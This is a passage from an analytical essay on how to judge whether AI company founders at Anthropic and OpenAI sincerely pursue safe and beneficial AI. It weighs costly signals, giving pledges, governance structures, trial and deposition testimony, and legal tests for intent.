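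Those nine years are some evidence, because impatient cheats would have given themselves away. But they mostly show that he can resist small temptations, and we learn much more from the largest temptation he has turned down.

AI makes this problem worse if it brings as much power as the founders expect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending money up front would not work, because an aggressive state gains even more from its rivals' trust than a peaceful one does, so it would spend the same amount and wait. Similarly, a founder who secretly wants to dominate the world with AGI has a strong reason to spend money on a reputation for safety now. However, he would be easier to stop than a superpower, since he depends on staff, suppliers and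 courts.

Patell and Guest also point out that aims can change after the signal. Someone who sincerely gave up money in 2021 may want power by 2031, when he is much closer to having it, or somebody else may be in charge of the organisation. So even a perfect signal can rule out only that a founder was insincere from the start, not that the aim changed later.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

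| Kind | When the signaller pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if he breaks his word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever he does later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever he does | Continuing to account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but he can earn some of it back | An investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

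Imbrie and his colleagues counted Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost, because the company would keep missing out on customers and attention. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising a competitor.

With most of their safety promises, AI companies are trying to tie their own hands, which works only if somebody will punish them for breaking their word. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it lost some goodwill among people who follow it closely, but nobody could fine it or make it stop.

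Reducible costs are rarer and more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. Similarly, a founder could sign a contract that would give half his shares to a charity he didn't control if his company dropped its promise to pause. This would make the promise far more believable than any blog post could.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

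In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the two sides later fell out over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 26 February 2026 Amodei announced that the company would not give way, although the Pentagon had threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk.

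The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon could have ended the contract through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, the government carried out its threat and went further. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk to national security and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

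Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In San Francisco, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and found it unlawful in August, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim". In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

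The rulings matter here because they affect how much the refusal cost Anthropic, though none of these judges had to decide whether its founders were sincere. In April the appeals court called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted by MeriTalk). *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the court the designation would probably hurt its revenue and its relations with investors, but a company asking a court for urgent help has a strong incentive to stress the damage. Government lawyers also narrowed the ban during the litigation. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* lists their assurances, including one that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work.

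The refusal doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At that rate, the whole Pentagon contract was worth about two days' revenue.

But Amodei couldn't have known this in February. If the government had enforced the ban as announced, Anthropic could have lost access to Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. That would have threatened the whole business, and Amodei refused knowing that the Pentagon might impose some version of the ban.

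Anthropic also gained a great deal of publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers among those asking to file briefs in the case. The founders probably expected their own staff and much of the AI safety community to admire the refusal. They are less likely to have expected the app downloads, and could hardly have counted on them to make up for losing Amazon.

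Anthropic's shareholders bore most of the cost, and the seven co-founders together held about a tenth of the company by the time it listed. The founders could have ended the dispute at any time by accepting the Pentagon's terms, so they had to keep choosing to refuse. They were still fighting in court in October, a month before the listing, although a settlement would have removed an awkward risk from the prospectus.

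An insincere founder would probably have signed in February, perhaps after negotiating wording vague enough to let him claim a victory. But he might have refused if he thought signing would drive away his best researchers, many of whom had joined Anthropic because of its principles. If 60% of committed founders and 25% of insincere ones would have refused, the likelihood ratio is 2.4 in favour of commitment. Those percentages are guesses, but a ratio as low as 1 is hard to defend.

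The refusal is much better evidence of sincerity about weapons and surveillance than about the dangers that Anthropic's founders discuss most. The company risked its relationship with the government to keep those two restrictions, but that same February it weakened its promise to pause, a commitment that might have made it fall behind its competitors. The founders evidently have principles they will make sacrifices for, but they may not be willing to give up their place at the frontier.

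### A pledge that the founders can take back

All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from Anthropic. When Amodei wrote about the pledge in January 2026, Forbes estimated that each of them had about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). At the price in November's share offering, each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and the pledges totalled $112 billion.

If the founders keep their pledges, it would be one of the largest acts of generosity ever. But the prospectus, as quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders have yet to decide how much to give, when, or to whom.

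So far, the pledge has cost the founders almost nothing, because they gain the reputation now and give the money later, if at all. An insincere founder would be glad to make the same pledge, particularly just before a listing that would make him enormously rich and attract criticism for it. The main thing holding the founders to their word is the embarrassment of breaking it, which hasn't stopped other rich people from breaking theirs. The Giving Pledge is a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, and only 36% of the original signatories who have since died had met it.

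Some evidence suggests that the founders' interest in giving predates their fortunes. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Amodei when they were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Kaplan told the story in April 2025 at the foundation that had organised the event they were driving to, so he had tailored the memory to a friendly audience. But he told it months before the pledge became news, and students with no money have little to gain from such a conversation.

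The pledge will become much better evidence as the founders become able to act on it. They can't sell most of their shares until some time in 2027, and the last restrictions may run until November. By then, the amount each of them promised may be worth five times what it was in January 2026, which is the kind of growing temptation to watch for under Sobel's model. How they give will also matter. Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities, have no annual payout requirement. A founder could therefore technically keep the pledge while no charity receives the money for decades. An early and irrevocable gift to an organisation that criticises Anthropic would be much more persuasive.

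Even if the founders honoured their pledges in full, each would still have about $4 billion, so the pledges would be weaker evidence about greed than their size suggests. They would also be evidence of general generosity rather than concern about AI, since a person could want to cure malaria and still be reckless about AI.

Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. This has already reduced every shareholder's stake. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their part of the gift was worth roughly $7 billion in late November. But the shares still belong to Anthropic, which wholly owns the fund and has not announced when it will start giving the money away.

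### Who controls Anthropic

Founders who care about status or power may be happy to give away money, so a better test of their sincerity is whether they have given up control. Anthropic's founders have given up some control but kept much more.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. In its prospectus, the company describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning that they don't profit when the company does. In October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

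The founders take a real risk under this arrangement, because a board they didn't choose could dismiss them. Few founders of a company worth $1.5 trillion accept that. However, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic chose the first trustees itself, and the trust has no say in day-to-day management or strategy. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

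An insincere founder might well have set up a similar trust. It would help him recruit people who worry about AI, and he could expect eminent outsiders with busy careers to leave a successful chief executive alone. The trust is therefore only mild evidence of sincerity until it does something the founders dislike, such as electing directors who delay a profitable model.

The founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most questions that shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it. If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

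The founders give up nothing for this share, so it isn't a costly signal. Someone who wanted to protect safety research from impatient investors would want it, and so would someone who simply enjoyed being in charge, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is also fairly normal for founders to ask for this kind of share. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

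The Class F share also makes the founders' pledge easier to keep. Normally, founders who give away most of their shares also give away most of their votes. An Anthropic co-founder keeps a say over the Class F share as long as they hold 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company listed. They could give away 98% of those shares and keep that say, so we would learn very little from the donation about how much they want power.

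The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, which leaves the trust as the main authority over the board. This counts modestly in their favour, because a founder who wanted to pass control to his children would have asked for different terms.

The founders do not seem to have paid for all this through a noticeably lower share price. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its stock, but the company had planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each and ended up charging $83. Investors might still have paid more for an ordinary company.

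### What OpenAI's founders gave up

OpenAI has made three commitments that its defenders often present as sacrifices.

| Commitment | Who bore the cost | Could OpenAI reverse it? | What an insincere founder would probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman took no direct equity | Altman | Yes, by giving him shares later | Taken shares if he wanted money, but not necessarily if he wanted control |
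| The company capped investors' profits | Investors and staff with equity | Yes, and it did in 2025 | Agreed to a cap high enough that it would rarely matter |
| A nonprofit controlled the company | Executives, whom the nonprofit's board could dismiss, and investors | Only if state officials let it | Agreed to it, then tried to escape when it became inconvenient |

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. OpenAI didn't give him a stake when it restructured in October 2025. Brockman's stake is worth $30 billion, so Altman has probably given up a similar amount or more. He was already rich, and nobody in 2019 expected OpenAI to become so valuable so soon, but it's still hard to see why someone interested mainly in money would do this.

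However, by not holding shares, Altman kept his vote on the most important questions. Under the rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. He also owned stakes in other companies that did business with OpenAI, so he could still benefit from its success. In 2017, he had been prepared to take a stake in the proposed for-profit company.

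His lack of equity is therefore quite strong evidence against the accusation that he was in it for the money. It is almost no evidence on whether he wanted to be in charge, because a founder who wanted power above all would also have gone without equity.

The profit cap looked cheapest to people who didn't believe in OpenAI's mission. Suppose one founder sees a 10% chance that AGI will earn investors $100 billion more than the cap allows, so he expects the cap to cost them $10 billion on average. A second founder privately thinks AGI is hype and puts the chance at one in 10,000, so he expects it to cost them only $10 million. In Spence's model, a signal works when it is less attractive to the people it is supposed to expose, but someone who was only pretending to believe in AGI would have found the cap easy to accept.

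The cap is better evidence against a different sort of insincerity. Someone who really expected AGI to make trillions of dollars, and wanted as much of that as possible for himself, would not have wanted it. Brockman and Sutskever both accepted it while holding equity, which counts a little in their favour. It counts for less in Altman's case, because he held no equity.

The nonprofit's control was the most serious of the three commitments, because its board could dismiss the people running the company. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he was back within five days. He had accepted the risk of dismissal in 2019, which is some evidence that he took the mission seriously, or that he didn't expect the board to use its power.

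The nonprofit still controls OpenAI in 2026, but this is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI's leaders dropped their plan to end that control only after talks with two states' attorneys general. Founders, sincere or not, tend to keep a commitment that state officials can enforce. The nonprofit can still appoint the company's directors, but most of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, so it is unlikely to overrule the company often.

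The same legal obstacles make the 2015 decision more impressive. By starting OpenAI as a charity, the founders put its assets under rules they couldn't simply cancel, and gave up the chance to own shares in it from the beginning. Someone who already planned to get rich from OpenAI would have avoided years of trouble and a lawsuit from Musk by starting an ordinary company. He might still have chosen a charity if he thought it was the only way to recruit researchers from Google, but the founders had other ways to attract them, including Musk's money and Y Combinator's stock. The choice is therefore better evidence of what they intended in 2015 than most of what they wrote about it.

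## What colleagues, former staff and rivals say

People who worked with a founder saw things that aren't recorded in any email or certificate, but they couldn't see his motives. A colleague's account of what he said in a meeting is usually much better evidence than the colleague's guess about why he said it.

The value of testimony depends partly on access, because someone who was in the room knows more than someone who heard about it afterwards. A detailed claim such as "he told me on Tuesday that the lawyers had approved the launch" is more useful than "he never cared", because the lawyers can contradict it. As with documents, several accounts count for more if they are independent. We should also believe people more readily when they lose money or friends by speaking, and when they made the same accusation before they fell out with the founder.

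### Dishonesty and the founding aim

Most of the testimony against Altman is about whether he told colleagues the truth in the years around 2023. That is a separate question from whether he wanted AI to benefit humanity in 2015, because a founder can repeatedly lie to his board for a cause he believes in. Honest founders can also lose interest in their cause.

The complaints matter for judging the founding aim mainly because they make Altman's own word less useful as evidence. His speeches about humanity were already weak evidence that he cares about it, since they are easy to give without meaning them, and they are even weaker if he lies easily.

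At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying, but also said that nobody had ever promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He explained that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

There is much less testimony about the aim itself. Some of it comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the investigation at length. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit. If so, he made them a promise that he denies making to Musk, though he may have meant it at the time.

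Farrow and Marantz also describe a fundraising idea that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation felt it had to fund the company. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious, and Clark later co-founded a competitor. But several people and documents from the time support the story, and such a plan is hard to reconcile with a wish to benefit all humanity.

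### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 by four votes to none, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that there was no single cause. Fortune (2026) reports that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Local News Matters, Tasha McCauley, another director, said they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

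Directors are good witnesses on this point, because they know what a chief executive did and didn't tell them. In one of their examples, an employee asked McCauley as she left a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told The New Yorker that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

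The board also relied on a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. In sworn testimony in October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He said he collected the memo's screenshots after a director, probably Adam D'Angelo, asked for them. His testimony describes a less thorough investigation than Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests.

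Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he hadn't contacted the people he named.

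Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his mind. He also thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had kept the memo from Altman, fearing Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, so Altman had no chance to answer it before the vote.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to them or misled them. If people are three times as likely to make this accusation against a habitual liar as against an honest manager, four independent accusations would give a likelihood ratio of 81, but four people repeating one person's story would give only 3. The true figure must be in between, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the directors, Toner and McCauley, relied heavily on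 Sutskever, but each also had some experience of their own. For example, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Murati is probably the best of the four witnesses on Altman's honesty. She worked closely with him and, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She now runs a competing startup, which is a reason for caution. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board to justify dismissing him, which someone inventing complaints to get rid of him would not have done.

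After Altman returned, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the dismissal is evidence about Altman's honesty but very little evidence about his aims. But according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman had insisted on a new board that "would work with me" as a condition of returning. OpenAI has also never published a written report of the investigation.

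### Altman's answers

Musk's lawyer first asked Altman in court, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that when the lawyer asked if he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he had not. Neither answer helps us judge his sincerity, because honest and dishonest executives could both give it.

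His answers on matters that others can check are more useful. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he had not mentioned when he told the Senate that he had no equity. The omission was misleading, though an indirect interest adds little support to the theory that money motivated him. He blamed his dismissal on miscommunication. He also said that he disagreed with the four witnesses, but was not aware of what they had said, which makes his disagreement hard to take seriously.

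### What the witnesses stood to lose

Sutskever had financial reasons to protect OpenAI. He estimated his stake at about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His denial that anyone promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit helped the company he part-owns, so it deserves less weight than his criticism of Altman. He also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but he wrote his memo criticising Altman before founding it.

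Sutskever's public statements have been much less consistent. Three days after Altman's dismissal, he said he deeply regretted his part in it and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). When he left in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and others, in a post that Fortune (2024) reprinted. Two years later he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

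Sutskever's regret is easy to reconcile with the memo, because he told the court that he had reversed himself out of fear that the firing would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). His resignation post fits the memo less well, but people are usually polite when they resign, particularly if they still own shares, so his sworn testimony is better evidence of what he thought.

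More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Murati and Sutskever both signed it despite their doubts about his honesty. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and would probably have lost the sale if the company had collapsed. Most of them might have signed for that reason even if they didn't admire Altman.

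A smaller group left in 2024 over safety. Jan Leike of the Superalignment team wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards, but he had already complained to his managers while at OpenAI. According to Farrow and Marantz, he told Murati that his team wasn't getting the promised computing power, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she was right, OpenAI had announced a commitment it could not be expected to keep.

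Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products. She and Leike both joined years after the founding, so they are good witnesses to a change in the company's priorities but have no direct knowledge of what the founders intended in 2015.

Many others left without saying anything. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Suppose that, without such an agreement, half of those with serious concerns would speak up. Silence would then be twice as likely from someone without serious concerns as from someone with them. If the agreement cuts the share who speak up to one in ten, silence is only about 1.1 times as likely, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from it.

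Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Few people would give up so much money to express an opinion they didn't hold, so his refusal suggests he was sincere, though it doesn't show he was right.

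Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with such a clause, signed by him. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but a chief executive who asks staff to trust him should know what the company can take from them when they leave. OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his shares and released most former employees from their promises.

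### Musk as an accuser

Musk has a stronger interest in discrediting Altman than any other witness. He runs xAI and offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI in 2025. He has also overstated his donations to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) notes that he claimed in 2023 to have donated $100 million, but said in court that the figure was $38 million.

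Musk's own plans for OpenAI were not especially charitable. In September 2017 Zilis told Brockman that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the proposed for-profit company. According to OpenAI, he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. When the talks failed, he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla with an initial budget of $1 billion. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure", and that he saw no way out except a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

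Musk told the court that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one. That position is coherent, but the Tesla proposal fits it badly. He also agreed that being for-profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. His answer about OpenAI's safety procedures could have come from someone who had never worked there. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about them, he said that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

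Musk would probably call Altman dishonest whether or not it was true, so his accusation is weak evidence. The emails he produced don't depend on his word, because Altman and Brockman wrote them in 2017, but his wish to win in 2026 could have influenced which ones he showed the court.

The same applies to the documents OpenAI used against Musk. Brockman, a defendant, testified that Musk had said people needed to know he was in charge. Brockman and Sutskever had written much the same thing to Musk in September 2017, which makes the testimony far more credible. But Musk's emails support part of his defence. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members and his own influence to fall to about 25%. Altman's most striking story, that Musk suggested passing control of the company to his children, is about a conversation and so is harder to check.

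Old messages can also contradict the side that produced them. Altman testified that Musk was fine with OpenAI's plans until ChatGPT became a success. But in October 2022, about five weeks before ChatGPT came out, Musk texted him that OpenAI's new valuation felt like "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." Musk's complaint also came before xAI, though he may be jealous of OpenAI's success now.

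### Leaving OpenAI and leaving Anthropic

Dario Amodei also competes with OpenAI, but he kept notes during the events that he says led him to leave. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. Before Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. Amodei says he found in June that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, and that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

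This is better evidence than a general complaint about Altman's character, because anyone with the contract can check whether the provision was there. It concerns OpenAI's aim as well as his honesty, since the clause was the company's main promise not to race. If the account is right, by 2019 Altman was either willing to weaken that promise for Microsoft's money or hadn't read the terms carefully.

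Amodei has not always given the deal such importance. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling AI. He stressed trust and a different vision of how to do it. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have accepted the deal and still resented a hidden term. But they make it hard to describe Anthropic's founding as a protest against commercial AI.

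Sutskever's deposition suggests a less flattering motive, the desire for power. He recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He thought Amodei's conditions were unfair, though he admitted he didn't know exactly what they were. He also described a call on the weekend after Altman's dismissal about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Both Amodeis joined the call and sounded excited, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. They may have been excited because they thought OpenAI was in unsafe hands, or because they wanted power.

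Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most in favour of the merger. She had worked with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. This is a reason to give her published praise of Anthropic less weight than such praise from an OpenAI director would usually get. It matters less for her testimony about Altman, which McCauley largely supported.

Anthropic's former employees have criticised it too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He included himself in this criticism and hoped to study poetry, so he had little to gain from attacking the company. But he gave few details that anyone could check. His letter is mild evidence that commercial pressure was changing Anthropic, but hardly any evidence that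 its founders were insincere when they started it.

Outsiders have heard much less of this kind about Anthropic than about OpenAI, but no lawsuit has made colleagues of Anthropic's founders testify about them. Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Even without such a clause, former employees who still own Anthropic shares have a financial reason to stay quiet.

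## How courts infer intent

Courts often have to decide whether somebody meant to keep a promise, and they rarely have a confession. Judges have therefore developed rules for inferring a state of mind from circumstances, and several of these rules are also useful outside court. The outcome of a particular lawsuit is often much less useful. For example, the jury in *Musk v. Altman* never had to decide whether anybody had lied.

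### When a broken promise is fraud

Promissory fraud means getting someone to rely on a promise that one does not intend to keep. The leading California case is *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996). Andrew Lazar alleged that a company had persuaded him to leave his job in New York and move to Los Angeles by promising him secure employment, when it was already planning a reorganisation that would eliminate his post. The California Supreme Court let him sue for fraud. It reasoned that a promise "necessarily implies the intention to perform" (quoted in the January 2026 order on FindLaw), so someone who promises without that intention misstates a fact about his own plans.

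Applied to a founder's promise, fraud has five elements, and a donor who sues has to prove all of them:

1. The founder made a promise that he did not intend to keep.
2. He knew that he did not intend to keep it.
3. He made it to get the donor to rely on it.
4. The donor did rely on it, and was reasonable to do so.
5. The donor suffered harm as a result.

Only the first two are about sincerity. If a founder lies to a donor who doesn't believe him but gives anyway, he has been insincere without committing fraud.

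A broken promise doesn't prove that the promise was insincere. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), a case about an unpaid finder's fee, the California Supreme Court held that "something more than nonperformance is required" to show that the promisor never meant to perform. Otherwise every breach of contract could become a fraud case. Bayes' rule supports this, because a broken promise is only weak evidence of insincerity if sincere people often break promises too.

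The court listed some circumstances that could supply the missing evidence: the promisor was insolvent, repudiated the promise hastily, never tried to perform it, or kept giving assurances after it was clear that he would not perform. Hasty repudiation doesn't fit OpenAI's founders, who ran a nonprofit for more than three years before adding a for-profit arm. Continued assurances fit them better, since Altman and Brockman were still reassuring Musk about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018. But those assurances count only if it was already clear that OpenAI would convert, and Brockman's notes suggest that he hadn't decided.

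### What a promise implies about intention

The law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass argue in *Insincere Promises* (2005) that a promise normally, but not necessarily, implies that the speaker intends to perform it. In their view, the speaker can change this default by saying more. A founder who tells a donor, "We'll stay a nonprofit if we can raise enough," implies only a conditional intention. If he converts the organisation to a for-profit after two years of failed fundraising, he may still have been honest with the donor.

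Ayres and Klass also distinguish between intending to keep a promise and being likely to keep it. Someone can sincerely intend to do something he knows he will probably fail to do, but a listener who hears a plain promise will usually assume better odds. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team may be an example. If Murati was right that the promise had never been realistic, a manager who knew this when OpenAI announced it would have misled the team even if he fully intended to look for the chips.

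A third kind of promisor hasn't decided whether to perform. Courts often ask whether a promisor intended not to perform, and this one had no such intention. But he also lacked the intention to perform, which his promise implied he had, so on Ayres and Klass's view he has still misrepresented himself. This seems right, and it matters because many founders are undecided about their company's structure for months at a time. They can avoid the problem by saying that they are undecided.

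### Comparing guilty and innocent explanations

Shareholders who sue an American company for fraud must describe facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of intent to deceive before they can demand its internal documents. The US Supreme Court clarified this standard in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), after shareholders accused Tellabs's chief executive of misleading them about demand for the company's products. The Court told judges to read all the allegations together and let a case go ahead only if the guilty explanation is at least as compelling as any innocent one.

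Justice Antonin Scalia thought this standard was too easy to meet. Suppose a jade falcon was stolen from a room that only A and B could enter. He asked whether anyone would say there was a strong inference that B was the thief. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the Court's opinion, replied that the falcon's owner would certainly think the inference strong enough to justify investigating B. Both had a point, because an even chance of guilt is a good reason to investigate somebody but a poor reason to call them a thief. Critics of AI companies often go straight from having a reason to investigate to making an accusation.

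For example, xAI published its revised safety policy about three months late. The guilty explanation is that it never meant to meet the deadline. The innocent explanation, that a young company was busy and badly organised, is more compelling, particularly since xAI did publish the policy. xAI had also quietly dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, which makes it look worse when the evidence is read together. But even then, the evidence suggests a company that doesn't take its public commitments very seriously more than one that lied about the deadline.

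### Sequence and procedure

Motives are even harder to establish when many people make a decision together. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court considered why a suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone some land for racially integrated housing. Of its roughly 64,000 residents, 27 were black. The Court said that judges could look at several things besides the effect of a decision:

- its historical background
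- the sequence of events that led to it
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the considerations that normally decide such questions
- minutes, reports and statements from the time.

The Court said the sequence of events would have looked suspicious if the suburb had always allowed apartment buildings on the land and then suddenly banned them on hearing of the plan for integrated housing. But the suburb had zoned the land for single-family homes since 1959 and had followed its normal procedures. The Court found that the plaintiffs had not proved a discriminatory purpose.

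The same questions work quite well for Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to relax its rule on protecting models against sophisticated insiders. The sequence of events looks bad, because the rule was about to apply for the first time, but the company's openness about the change counts in its favour. Minutes of the discussion would help most, because they could show who proposed the change. The timing would matter much less if security staff had recommended it months earlier than if the people in charge of the launch had requested it.

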